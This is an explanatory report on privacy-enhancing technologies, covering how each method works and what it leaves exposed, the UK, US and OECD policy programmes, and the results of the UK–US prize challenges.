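# Privacy-Enhancing Technologies: The Methods, the Policy Programme and Their Use in AI Oversight

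## Choosing a technology: what each one protects and what it leaves exposed

Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) are techniques that allow computation on data while limiting what anyone learns about it. They come from cryptography, statistics and chip design, and the oldest ideas date from around 1980. Since 2019, scientific academies and governments have promoted them as a way to use health, financial and other sensitive records, and AI governance researchers have proposed using them to examine AI models that a company will not hand over. *From privacy to partnership* (2023), a report by the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, covers six: secure multi-party computation, homomorphic encryption, trusted execution environments, differential privacy, federated learning and synthetic data. Their shared label can mislead buyers, because the six protect different things and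 fail in different ways.

Suppose three hospitals want to know how many of their patients, in total, had a serious complication after a certain operation. Hospital A has counted 120 cases, B has 85 and C has 240. They are not allowed to pool their records, and none of them wants the others to see its count. One danger is that somebody might see a record or a single hospital's count during the calculation. Input privacy protects against this by ensuring that no participant in a computation sees another party's raw data.

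The other danger is that the published result reveals facts about individuals in the data. If the hospitals publish a total of 445 in the morning and 446 in the afternoon, after adding one patient's file, anyone who knows whose file it was can tell how that patient's operation went. Output privacy means preventing this kind of disclosure.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), rates each technology for input privacy and output privacy in a table in *How can PETs help with data protection compliance?* Only differential privacy gets an unqualified yes for output privacy, and no technology in the table gets a yes for both.

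### Secure multi-party computation

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result while each keeps its input secret. Most versions use secret sharing, in which each party splits its number into random pieces. Suppose hospitals A, B and C each have a count to keep secret. Each hospital picks two random numbers between 0 and 999, then chooses a third so that the three add up to its count, ignoring the thousands. Hospital A, whose count is 120, might pick 713 and 256. Its third piece must then be 151, because 713 + 256 + 151 = 1,120, which is 120 without the thousands. A keeps 713 and sends 256 to B and 151 to C. The other two hospitals split and share their counts in the same way.

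| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's count, 120 | 713 | 256 | 151 |
| B's count, 85 | 402 | 918 | 765 |
| C's count, 240 | 67 | 531 | 642 |
| Column total without the thousands | 182 | 705 | 558 |

Each hospital announces the total of its own column. The three totals add up to 1,445, and dropping the thousands gives 445, the right answer. B holds one piece of A's count, 256, but that number is random and could just as well have come from a hospital with 12 cases or 700. Dropping the thousands matters because ordinary shares can reveal something about the number being split. The ICO's worked example in *What is secure-multiparty computation (SMPC) and what does it do?* splits £10,000 into ordinary sums of £5,000, £2,000 and £3,000, so whoever receives the £5,000 share knows that the sender spent at least that much. The ICO warns that a real protocol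 needs extra steps to stop the shares from leaking.

The hospitals still have to trust one another not to collude. Every protocol has a threshold, and if more parties than that collude, they can reconstruct the secret inputs. When only three hospitals take part and the sum is published, A and B can work out C's count whatever the threshold is, by subtracting their own counts from 445 to get 240. Cryptography can't prevent this, because they need only the published sum and their own counts.

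The other weakness is inaccurate input, whether accidental or deliberate. If B types 850 instead of 85, the total is wrong by 765 and nobody can inspect the inputs to find the error, so the ICO recommends range checks and contracts on accuracy. The ICO also says that this method makes it hard to remove duplicate records and to match records that do not quite agree, which is a problem for hospitals that share patients.

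In multi-party computation, adding secret numbers takes little work, but multiplying two of them requires the parties to exchange messages, and a large calculation contains many multiplications. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) identifies communication and the need to stay online as the main burdens of running AI models this way. *Cerium* (2025) reports that one system combining multi-party computation with encryption takes 91 seconds to process 128 tokens (word fragments) with BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, even on a local network. Without protection, a single graphics chip does the same work in under a hundredth of a second.

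### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data without decrypting it. A client encrypts its input and sends it to a server. The server adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers, called ciphertexts, and returns an encrypted answer, which the client decrypts with a secret key it never shared. Unlike the parties to a multi-party protocol, the client can go offline while the server computes.

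A cloud company could add up the hospitals' three encrypted counts. But if A holds the key and the cloud company passes along the separate ciphertexts as well as their sum, A can read everyone's count. This is why the ICO says homomorphic encryption provides input privacy only "in some cases". The hospitals can split the key among themselves, but that again requires a multi-party protocol.

The cost comes mostly from upkeep. Each multiplication uses up some of a ciphertext's capacity, and after a fixed number of them the server has to run a slow refresh called a bootstrap. One pass of Llama-3-8B, a mid-sized open language model from 2024, needs 5,890 bootstraps in the set-up that *Cerium* describes. The timings there, all on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip, show how the penalty grows with the model:

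| Task | Encrypted | Unencrypted | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier (ResNet-20) | 0.62 s | 0.003 s | about 200 times |
| BERT-Base, 128 tokens | 36.1 s | 0.007 s | about 5,000 times |
| Llama-3-8B, first token after a 128-token prompt | 370 s | 0.03 s | about 12,000 times |

Eight newer chips bring the Llama figure down to 43 seconds. Fan and colleagues got much the same single-chip result, 366.4 seconds, with a different system in September 2026. Both systems were timed reading a prompt. Writing a reply is harder, because the server must feed each new token back in as input without learning what it is. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, ran that whole loop under encryption with GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards. The prompt step took 4,630 seconds and each further token 544, so a reply of twenty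 tokens would take more than four hours. In March 2026 Intel demonstrated a dedicated chip that is about 5,000 times faster at such work than its best CPUs, The Stack reported. Because that comparison is with CPUs, the same speedup can't be assumed for the graphics-chip timings. For now the method suits small calculations, or overnight jobs where secrecy is worth the wait.

Fan and colleagues assume that the server runs the agreed calculation, though it may try to read the data. A dishonest server could compute something else, and encryption alone would not expose it. The method also handles only additions and multiplications, so they replace the model's other functions with polynomials that approximate them well over an expected range of values. They calibrated the range on ordinary text and added safety margins, but they do not guarantee that every input will stay inside it.

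### Enclaves

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a part of a processor that keeps code and data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's operator can't read them. The data is unencrypted only inside the chip, where the program runs at close to normal speed. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) report an overhead below 5%, compared with the thousandfold slowdowns described above. They used an enclave to let an AI developer and an outside evaluator keep secrets from each other. Hospitals could use one in the same way to count cases. Each would send its file to a rented machine, where a short program would add up the cases, and the machine would then delete everything except the total.

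Before sending anything, a hospital needs to know that the machine is running that short program. Attestation is meant to confirm this through a signed report from the hardware stating which software an enclave is running. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each layer of software from the firmware up. The chip signs the list of fingerprints with a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The hospital checks the signature, checks that the report contains a random number it has just supplied (which rules out an old report), and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. It gets the expected fingerprints by building the published source code itself, or from an auditor who has done so. If the code is not public, the fingerprints show only that the enclave is running a particular version of the software, not what that software does.

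Secure enclaves are more vulnerable to physical attack than Trask and colleagues suggest. They argue that a cloud provider could not recover the data by physically inspecting the memory, and that the provider and the chip maker would have to collude to break the guarantee. But in two of the physical attacks published since 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, researchers attached a device to a server's memory and extracted secrets from running enclaves. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, traces both attacks to the way current chips encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can fix, and considers waiting for that change unrealistic as of 2026. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail works against the newest Intel and AMD enclaves and also undermines attestation for Nvidia's graphics chips, on which AI models run.

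On some chips, an attacker can take the key that signs attestation reports and use it to forge them, so the damage extends beyond the machine under attack. Someone with a compromised server in a back room can pass it off as a machine in a guarded data centre. Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* announcement (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD takes the same position. Customers therefore have to find out for themselves who can touch the machine, because attestation does not report it. Sakurai proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each chip it owns, so that a customer can check whose machine is answering. The check adds about five milliseconds. It does not protect against an insider at that organisation, so customers still need some trust in the operator, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary. Physical access is also not always necessary.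 *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes the extraction of a root secret from an older AMD server chip by software alone.

### Differential privacy

Everything so far protects the hospitals' inputs and then hands over an exact answer. Differential privacy works on the answer. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any result, and the data holder meets the limit by adding random noise. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A calculation M satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

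Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Epsilon (ε) sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so no result is more than about 2.7 times as likely with a given patient's data included as without it.

One patient can change a count by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/ε, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. At ε = 1, the chance that the noise exceeds 3 in either direction is e^−3, or about 5%. Boston University's *Lecture 3* gives the same 95% error bound, ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3. With a true count of 445, the hospitals would therefore publish a figure between 442 and 448 about 95% of the time. The noise hides the difference between the morning's 445 and the afternoon's 446, and the published figure is still accurate enough for planning surgery. For a rare complication with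 four cases, however, an error of 3 would make the figure useless.

The limit also restricts how well an attacker can work out whether a given person is in the data. According to lecture slides from OpenDP, an open-source project for differential privacy software, the share of members the attacker correctly identifies is at most e^ε times the share of non-members the attacker mistakes for members. At ε = 1, an attacker who mistakes 5% of non-members for members can correctly identify at most about 14% of members.

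The limit weakens with each query. If the hospitals answered the same question ten times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers to get closer to the true count. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) describes composition, the rule for combining several analyses of the same people, as the method's most important property. In its basic form, the epsilons add up. Ten counts at ε = 1 about the same patients come to ε = 10, where the factor is about 22,000 and the bound on the attacker rules out practically nothing. To keep the total at 1, each count could have only ε = 0.1, which means noise of scale 10 and an error above 30 about 5% of the time. A vendor who quotes an ε should therefore be able to say whether it covers one query or all of them. In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finalised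 guidelines to help buyers assess such claims, giving the example of a vendor's guarantee that re-identification will be impossible.

Differential privacy gives no input privacy, because whoever adds the noise normally sees the raw records first. It also reduces accuracy, and for language models the loss is large. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy from the start. At each step, Google limited how much any one sequence of text could change the model, then added noise to the combined update. The noise matters less when each step averages over more text, so Google used batches of roughly 518,000 sequences and trained on 2,048 of its TPU chips. The earlier *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the trade-offs between computing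 power, privacy and the amount of data in such training.

VaultGemma has a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2. It correctly answered 52% of an easy set of school science questions, compared with 71% for Gemma 3, Google's non-private model of the same size. On a set of trivia questions, it scored 11% to Gemma 3's 40%. Some of that gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe, but Sinha and colleagues rate VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. When they prompted it with the openings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorised text, whereas they found some in every non-private Gemma model.

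The guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than one person. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and the accounting treats the copies as separate. For a short document included seven times, simple addition gives a limit nearer ε = 14 than the stated ε = 2. Someone whose details appear on hundreds of web pages gets very little protection from the guarantee.

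### Federated learning

If the hospitals want a predictive model instead of a count, they could use federated learning, which trains one model across several data holders. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the partly trained model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and sends back only the changes to the model. The server merges these changes into a better model, and the cycle repeats. Google uses this method for its phone keyboard. The records stay where they are and accuracy drops little, but the method does not fully solve the privacy problem.

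Federated learning can still expose patient records, because each update sent to the server is computed from them. For example, a hospital might train a very simple model, which predicts risk as a weight times the patient's age plus a constant, for one step on one patient aged 63. If the prediction error is 0.4, the change to the constant is proportional to 0.4 and the change to the weight is proportional to 0.4 times 63, or 25.2. The server can divide 25.2 by 0.4 to get the patient's age. Recovery is harder with real updates, which blend many patients and involve many more weights, but the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) warns in *The UK-US Blog Series on Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2023) that attackers can sometimes still recover training data from them. Attackers can also sometimes infer training data from the finished model, as they can with models trained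 in any other way.

So on its own, federated learning gives neither input nor output privacy in the ICO's sense, and the hospitals have to trust whoever runs the server. To fix this, the hospitals usually split their updates into random pieces, as they did with their counts, so that the server learns only the sum. They also add noise so that the final model does not expose individual patients.

### Synthetic data

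Synthetic data means artificial records that resemble a real dataset. The data holder fits a statistical model, called the generator, to the real table and uses it to produce new rows. Researchers can open the synthetic table in a spreadsheet, which none of the other five technologies allows. The table looks anonymous because no row belongs to a real patient.

A generator trained on real people's records can reproduce some of them too closely. If hospital B has treated one 94-year-old with a rare disease, a generator that fits the data closely may produce a record of a 94-year-old with the same disease and most of the same history. A looser fit lowers that risk but also loses the unusual cases that researchers often care about. The Royal Society lists "privacy enhancement unclear" among the limitations of the technique, and the ICO's table has a no in both columns. Training the generator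 with differential privacy limits the risk, because whatever anyone later does with a differentially private result stays within the same ε, and this includes producing artificial rows. The data holder still handles the real records, and the noise reduces accuracy. A hospital can give synthetic records to researchers who study regional COVID-19 trends, as in the ICO's example, but it cannot use them to treat patients.

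### Matching needs to technologies

Most applications need to protect data both during the calculation and when someone reads the result, and no single technology does both. The three hospitals could combine secret sharing with differential privacy. Before splitting its count, each hospital adds its own Laplace noise of scale 1, rounded to a whole number. Secret sharing hides the counts during the calculation, and the noise hides individual patients in the total. If A and B collude, they can subtract their own counts and noise from the total, but C's noise remains, so C's patients keep the full ε = 1 protection. Because the total contains noise from all three hospitals, its typical error is about 1.7 times what it would be if a trusted party had seen all the counts and added noise once.

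| Need | Technology to start from | What it leaves exposed | What to combine it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A joint statistic from several organisations that may not see one another's data | Secure multi-party computation | The result; false inputs; collusion | Differential privacy; range checks |
| A small or slow calculation on an outside server that must not read the data | Homomorphic encryption | The result; a server that computes something else; inputs of other parties if one party holds the key | A key split among the parties; differential privacy if others will read the result |
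| A heavy calculation on secret data at near-normal speed | Enclave with attestation | Anything that a person with physical access can extract; the result | Proof of who holds the machine; differential privacy |
| Public statistics about people, or the release of a model trained on their data | Differential privacy | Raw records before the noise goes in | Secure multi-party computation or an enclave |
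| One model from records that have to stay on site | Federated learning | Model updates; the finished model | Secret sharing or homomorphic encryption for the updates; differential privacy for the model |
| Row-by-row data for researchers or software testers | Synthetic data | Rare individuals whom the generator copies; the real records during training | Differential privacy in the generator's training |

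## Judging the policy programme: what the reports asked for and what governments did

When the Royal Society first surveyed these technologies in 2019, most had decades of research behind them but few users. Over the next six years the Royal Society, the US government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares their policies, published reports on how to get them used more widely. The reports largely agreed on the problem: organisations did not understand the tools, could not check vendors' claims and did not know whether the law would accept the results. Governments responded with guidance, research grants and competitions. They made much less progress on national coordination, routine use in public services and deciding which analyses should happen.

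### Two Royal Society reports

The Royal Society's *Protecting privacy in practice* (2019) covered enclaves, homomorphic encryption, secure multi-party computation, differential privacy and personal data stores, which are apps or services where people keep their own data and choose who may use it. The Society's 2023 report left out personal data stores and added federated learning and synthetic data. In both reports, the Society rated how ready each technology was.

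| Technology | Rating in 2019 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Enclaves | Product | Product |
| Homomorphic encryption | Product for the most limited kind, proof of concept for the fully general kind | In use, the fully general kind on a smaller scale |
| Secure multi-party computation | Product for two narrow tasks, otherwise between proof of concept and pilot | No change |
| Differential privacy | Pilot | Proof of concept, in use |
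| Personal data stores | Product | Not rated |
| Federated learning | Not rated | Product, in use |
| Synthetic data | Not rated | Proof of concept, in use |

The two narrow tasks are finding the entries that two lists share (private set intersection) and looking up a database record without revealing which one.

These ratings are a guide to what a buyer can get, not to how well it protects anything. Enclaves have the top rating in both years, although the Royal Society warned each time that many side-channel attacks were possible, which deduce a secret from signs such as timing or power use. The labels are also crude. Differential privacy still counted as a proof of concept in 2023, although the US Census Bureau had already used it to publish 2020 census results.

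The Royal Society made seven recommendations in 2019, including that government departments adopt PETs early and be open about the results, that the ICO publish guidance, and that the National Cyber Security Centre advise public bodies. Four years later it found that little had changed. Awareness was still low, and few organisations, especially in the public sector, were willing to experiment with data protection. There were hardly any standards specific to PETs, so an organisation without its own experts had no way to judge how much accuracy it would lose by using a given product or what the product would leave exposed. The Royal Society also blamed a shortage of clear examples with a public benefit, which is hard to fix while no organisation wants to go first. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist, told Computer Weekly that responsible organisations had held back because they feared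 copying the invasive habits of some technology companies.

The Royal Society's 2023 report also made a new argument for PETs, that they let organisations work together on data that none of them would hand over. It borrowed the phrase "Partnership Enhancing Technologies", and its examples ranged from health research to giving outside researchers access to social media data. The new argument better describes what secure multi-party computation does for the three hospitals, whose counts were not at risk until they wanted a joint total. It also makes the business case easier to state, because a hospital can compare the cost with the value of an answer it could not otherwise get.

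### What the UK did

The most ambitious of the Royal Society's eight recommendations in 2023 was that the UK government should write a national PETs strategy. The Society wanted public bodies and civil society to run the resulting data networks for the public good, and a roadmap for public sector adoption, with standards and clear responsibilities for regulators. The UK does not appear to have adopted such a strategy. It ran prize challenges with the United States, and its regulator wrote guidance.

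The ICO published that guidance in June 2023, four years after the Royal Society first asked for it. Besides the ratings of input and output privacy, its main contribution was to explain how PETs fit into data protection law. An organisation can use PETs to show that it built privacy into a system from the start, but the ICO warns that the processing must still be lawful, fair and transparent. It tells organisations to assess the risks before they choose a technology, and says not every PET makes data anonymous. Hospitals that train a model by federated learning therefore still need a legal basis for using their patients' records, even though the records stay on site.

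This provides part of the clarification the Royal Society wanted. It does not give a hospital a budget or a supplier for PETs, or a reason to adopt them before others do, and it does not require anyone to use them.

### The US strategy

In March 2023, the US National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across federal agencies, published the *National Strategy to Advance Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics*. The strategy set five priorities: governance, research, moving research into practice, training, and international collaboration. Under these it made sixteen recommendations, several of which address problems that a buyer will face.

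One is legal uncertainty. Most US privacy laws predate usable PETs, and nobody had determined how far the technologies meet the legal standards for removing identities from data, or how legal terms such as "disclosure" apply to them. The council asked regulators to work this out with developers and users. Even with a PET, a project that combines health and education records, for example, may have to satisfy more than one privacy law.

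The council also admitted that early users of differential privacy had not found a general method for choosing ε, and that without standards an outside auditor would struggle to tell how strong a system's protection was. It called for research on metrics, for technical standards and for an authoritative guide to which technology suits which problem.

The council also wanted federal agencies to run pilots, but it acknowledged that a pilot has limited value if the agency cannot adopt the technology afterwards. It proposed that every pilot include a plan for adoption, and that the government consider a centre of excellence to help agencies with planning and purchasing. One of its case studies was a 2022 pilot in which the UN PET Lab, a group of national statistical offices, let countries compare import and export figures without full access to one another's data. To keep the risk low, the lab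 used trade data that was already public. The pilot therefore showed that the software could connect several countries, but it could not show that any of them would trust it with confidential data.

The most political proposal was a steering group with members from government, industry, universities, civil society and vulnerable communities. It would define the minimum rights and responsibilities of everyone involved, and consider how to keep large private datasets from becoming data monopolies.

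### What survived the change of administration

Seven months later, President Biden set deadlines for parts of this programme in Executive Order 14110 on AI. He gave NIST 365 days to write guidelines for evaluating differential privacy. He gave the National Science Foundation (NSF) 120 days to fund a research network on PETs with the Department of Energy, and 240 days to start working with other agencies to find uses for PETs in their work. The order defined PETs loosely. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The AI Executive Order and Considerations for Federal Privacy Policy*, the definition covered any software, hardware or technique for mitigating the privacy risks of data processing, including by improving storage and security. An agency could therefore have counted fairly ordinary security measures as PETs.

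President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (law firm Wiley, *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). Three days later he signed another order, also on GovInfo, directing officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one.

NIST released draft differential privacy guidelines in December 2023, in response to Biden's order, and still published the final version about six weeks after the order was revoked. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) provides flow charts, interactive tools and sample code that show how different amounts of noise affect privacy and usefulness. It does not settle the question that the council had left open in 2023. Gary Howarth, a co-author, told NIST that there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness, and that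 users must work it out each time. He also pointed out that small groups stand out in data and may need more noise.

The research network survived too. NSF and the Department of Energy had chosen the Future of Privacy Forum's education foundation to lead it, and its work was to include the regulatory barriers to adoption. The Forum's *FPF Hosts Frontiers Workshop on Privacy, AI, and Emerging Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the network was still holding events with federal funding in June 2026. Its output so far consists of workshop proceedings, issue briefs and accounts of particular uses, such as the Forum's study of homomorphic encryption for catching financial fraud across jurisdictions. These help with the shortage of examples, but the network cannot require agencies to buy the technologies.

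The outgoing administration also published the National Science and Technology Council's *National Privacy Research Strategy* (2025), an update of a 2016 document, in January 2025, the month of the revocation. Its six priorities are mostly about understanding privacy, including what people prefer, how to build those preferences into systems, how to make data collection more transparent and how to reduce the risks from AI. It also lists fifteen federal activities, including a PETs Lab run by NIST and the Census Bureau, and an NSF programme called *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice* that funds work on usable systems. NIST (2025) had also launched a PETs testbed by then. The list includes neither the centre of excellence nor the steering group. Their absence is weak evidence because the list covers research, but there is no sign elsewhere that the government set up either one.

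Congress could have put some of this into law, which a new president could not have revoked alone. Representative Haley Stevens's Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act would have had NSF support research on PETs. The House passed it by 354 votes to 36, according to the Benton Institute's *House Passes the Privacy Enhancing Technology Research Act*. The bill was then referred to a Senate committee, the last action listed in ProPublica's *Bills Similar to H.R.847 in Other Congresses*, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. A related bill from November 2023, which would have had the White House coordinate work on PETs across agencies, is also defunct, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Promoting Digital Privacy Technologies Act*. Given the House margin, Stevens's bill probably stalled because it was nobody's priority in the Senate rather than because of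 opposition to PETs.

A broader bill, which House Republicans proposed in April 2026, may matter more. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero's *SECURE Data Act* describes it as the first major federal consumer privacy bill in years. By June it had reached a subcommittee hearing, and the transcript is in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*. The bill would exempt de-identified data altogether, as long as the company publicly commits not to re-identify anyone and binds by contract whoever receives the data. It does not set up a PETs programme, but the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *The SECURE Data Act*, written for the advertising industry, calls its lighter treatment of such data a powerful incentive to adopt PETs. That incentive could do more for adoption than any of the strategies, though the motive would be advertisers' wish to keep measuring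 and modelling audiences.

### The OECD's comparison and its turn to AI models

The OECD's March 2023 survey of many countries, *Emerging privacy-enhancing technologies*, found that governments mostly deal with PETs indirectly, through general duties to design systems with privacy in mind, remove identities from data and keep data secure. Regulators add guidance, and some governments fund research, run contests or set up sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under a regulator's supervision. The UK and the United States fit this pattern, and a law telling organisations which PET to use is unlikely to come soon.

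By June 2025 the OECD had turned to AI. Its *Sharing trustworthy AI models with privacy-enhancing technologies* (2025) distinguishes two types of use. One protects the data that goes into a model, for example when hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. The OECD names enclaves, federated learning and secure multi-party computation for this purpose. The other lets organisations build or share a model confidentially, for example when a company wants a partner to use its model without getting a copy. The OECD names differential privacy, enclaves and homomorphic encryption for this second use.

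The second type widens the purpose of PETs, because the secret may be a company's intellectual property rather than anything about a person's private life. The tools on the OECD's list are not interchangeable. For most large language models only enclaves are practical, because homomorphic encryption is too slow and differential privacy does not hide the model. The OECD warns that PETs are not "silver bullets" and that combining them makes up for some weaknesses but leaves a difficult balance between usefulness, efficiency and ease of use. It advised governments to provide guidance, sandboxes and support for research, much of which the Royal Society had already asked for in 2019.

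### Who decides what the analysis is for

The main objection to the programme is that PETs protect data without settling whether an analysis should happen or who gains power from it. Suppose an immigration authority wants to know which people on its list have been to a certain hospital. With private set intersection, the authority would learn the matches and nothing about any other patient, and the hospital need not see the authority's list. Even if the technology worked perfectly, some sick people would stop going to hospital. Differential privacy would rule out a list of names, but officers could still use a noisy count of such patients in each district to decide where to look.

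Michael Veale, a law scholar at University College London, made the argument about power in the *Guardian* in July 2020. He had helped to design a contact-tracing protocol that kept data on people's phones, and Apple and Google had built a similar system into their operating systems. Veale accepted that the system was good for individual privacy, but he objected that the two companies could now determine what kind of app a national health authority could run, without collecting the data. Rules that cover only the accumulation of personal data will miss this kind of power. PETs make it easier to exercise, because a company that controls the devices no longer needs to accumulate the data.

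The Royal Society conceded part of this, writing that data protection is only one aspect of privacy and that in most cases PETs "do not address how data or the output of data analysis is used". It recommended research into whether PETs could strengthen monopolies or help a state link datasets for surveillance, and cited the civil liberties group Liberty's campaign against data sharing for immigration enforcement. The US council similarly admitted that using these technologies "does not guarantee the safe use of data" and cannot make up for illegitimate collection.

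But the Royal Society also thinks this could change as the technologies mature, and cites a Meta survey as an example. The survey collected personal data, encrypted the answers and split them into shares held by outside parties such as universities. Nobody can run an analysis unless every holder of a share approves it. As well as hiding data, secret sharing can therefore give several institutions a veto that the company cannot override by itself. This answers the claim that PETs have no bearing on how data is used. The survey's respondents hold no shares, however, and the value of the veto depends on who does and what they are willing to refuse.

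Someone still has to choose the holders and give them grounds for refusing. UK data protection law provides some of these grounds, because an unlawful analysis stays unlawful however well the parties hide their inputs. In the United States, the steering group was supposed to consider analyses that undermine democratic values. Without it, the decision whether to allow them falls mostly to the organisations that hold the data.

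## Checking that a system works: the UK–US prize challenges and a cancer data pilot

Of the measures the UK and US governments took to promote PETs, the prize challenges of 2022 and 2023 are the most informative for a buyer, because outsiders attacked the results. Teams built complete systems for a set task. Red teams, groups asked to attack a system to find its weaknesses, then had the code and two and a half weeks to break them. Such attacks test the software as written, which a security proof of the design does not cover.

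NIST's *U.S.-U.K. Privacy-Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Prize Challenge* puts the combined prize pool at $1.6 million. Teams first submitted a technical paper, and NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges* counts 76 entries, of which 12 won prizes. Teams then had to turn their proposals into running software. Qi's *Meet the Final Winners of the U.S. PETs Prize Challenge* reports that in the US contest only seven teams completed a system for one task and four for the other. The drop suggests that a private system is much easier to describe than to build, but it is not a failure rate, because the 76 entries came from both countries and some teams may have run out of time or money.

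### Two tasks on artificial data

One task was to help SWIFT, the network through which banks send one another payment instructions, spot anomalous payments. SWIFT sees the amount, the currency, the time and the two accounts. It doesn't see the flags that each bank keeps on its accounts, which show, for example, that an account is frozen or under monitoring. A payment to a frozen account is suspicious, but a bank can't simply hand over a list of the customers it is watching. Innovate UK Business Connect told teams in its *Financial Crime Prevention Technical Brief* (2022) to treat the flags as sensitive and protect them from every other party, including SWIFT. The data had about four million rows covering a month of invented payments among 50 institutions.

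The other task was to predict who would catch a disease in the coming week, using the previous 56 days of health records. The data came from a University of Virginia simulation of an outbreak among about 7.7 million artificial residents of the state, with 186 million contacts between them. The organisers divided the data along administrative boundaries, so each participant saw only the contacts within its own region, even though people travel between regions.

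Both tasks called for federated learning with added protection for the data during training and for the finished model. The organisers excluded enclaves because every system had to run on the same standard hardware, so the contest provides no evidence for or against enclaves.

Judges planned to give up to 35 points out of 100 for privacy, 20 for accuracy, 20 for efficiency and scalability, and 25 for innovation, usability and adaptability. The privacy score depended on how much information leaked at a given accuracy, and on whether the team could demonstrate its guarantees to a regulator. Because a model can be perfectly private by learning nothing, a system had to reach a minimum in both privacy and accuracy before it could score on anything else.

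The measure of accuracy was the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of the payments a model picks out that really are anomalous, and recall is the share of all anomalous payments that it finds. The model ranks payments from most to least suspicious. Going down the list, with Pₙ and Rₙ as the precision and recall after n payments,

AUPRC = Σ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) × Pₙ

Suppose a model ranks five payments from most to least suspicious, and the anomalous ones are first and third. Precision is 1 when the model finds the first anomaly and 2/3 when it finds the second. Each anomaly accounts for half of the recall, so the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of anomalies in the data, about 0.01 in the challenge. Ordinary accuracy would be useless because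 a model that called every payment normal would be right 99% of the time.

### Payments: accurate models and exposed flags

Scarlet Pets, a team from Rutgers University, won the US payments contest. Asif, Min and colleagues, in *U.S.-U.K. PETs Prize Challenge*, describe a design that comes down to five steps:

1. The banks jointly choose a secret key and keep it from SWIFT.
2. Each bank scrambles the number, name and address of every valid account without a flag, using the key. It records the results in a Bloom filter, a long row of zeros in which each entry turns a few positions into ones.
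3. SWIFT merges the rows, so that a position is one if any bank has a one there.
4. For each payment, SWIFT sends a fingerprint of both accounts' details to the sending bank, which returns them scrambled with the key. SWIFT looks up the matching positions. If any of them is zero, the account either has a flag or has different details at its bank.
5. SWIFT adds this answer to its record of the payment and trains an ordinary model made of many small decision trees. It adds noise to other sensitive inputs, such as how often an account sends money.

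Adding the banks' data raised the AUPRC from 0.91 to 0.97. With ε = 1, the federated version did about as well as one trained with all the data in one place. Training took 17 minutes on SWIFT's side and less than a minute at each bank.

The ε of 1 does not cover the flags. The noise is added to SWIFT's own inputs, but SWIFT receives the Bloom filter's answer without noise. Wrong account details produce the same answer as a flag, so the answer is slightly ambiguous. But if an earlier payment with the same details went through, SWIFT knows the details were correct and can usually conclude that the account is flagged.

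Asif and colleagues concede much of this in a passage on "inevitable" leakage, where they list what SWIFT can learn, including whether an account's flag makes its payments anomalous. They considered splitting the finished model so that nobody holds all of it, but judged this too slow for processing payments. They also prove that SWIFT learns nothing beyond its agreed output. A correct proof may still not help the bank's customer, because that output includes the answer about the account. The proof also assumes that no bank colludes with SWIFT. All the banks hold the same key, so any one of them could give it to SWIFT, which could then check any account against the filter.

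The red team from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, focused on these flags. According to its summary in Qi, it found attacks that worked across different systems and revealed with near-perfect accuracy whether an account had a flag. The team has not published how the attacks worked or which systems they broke, so its result does not show whether Scarlet Pets was vulnerable.

Another finalist's design suggests why such attacks might carry over from one system to another. Visa Research had SWIFT calculate two scores for each payment, one assuming a normal account and one assuming a flagged account. The bank and SWIFT then used secure multi-party computation to select the right score without the bank revealing the flag. But if SWIFT sees the selected score, it can work out the flag by comparing that score with the two it calculated, unless noise obscures the result. The cryptography provides input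 privacy by hiding the flag during the computation, but it doesn't provide output privacy, because the result can still reveal the flag. This problem arises whenever a model's predictions depend heavily on one secret fact.

Asif and colleagues list the following AUPRC scores for the US teams:

| Team | US award | All data in one place | Three federated set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet Pets | First | 0.97 | 0.98, 0.97, 0.89 |
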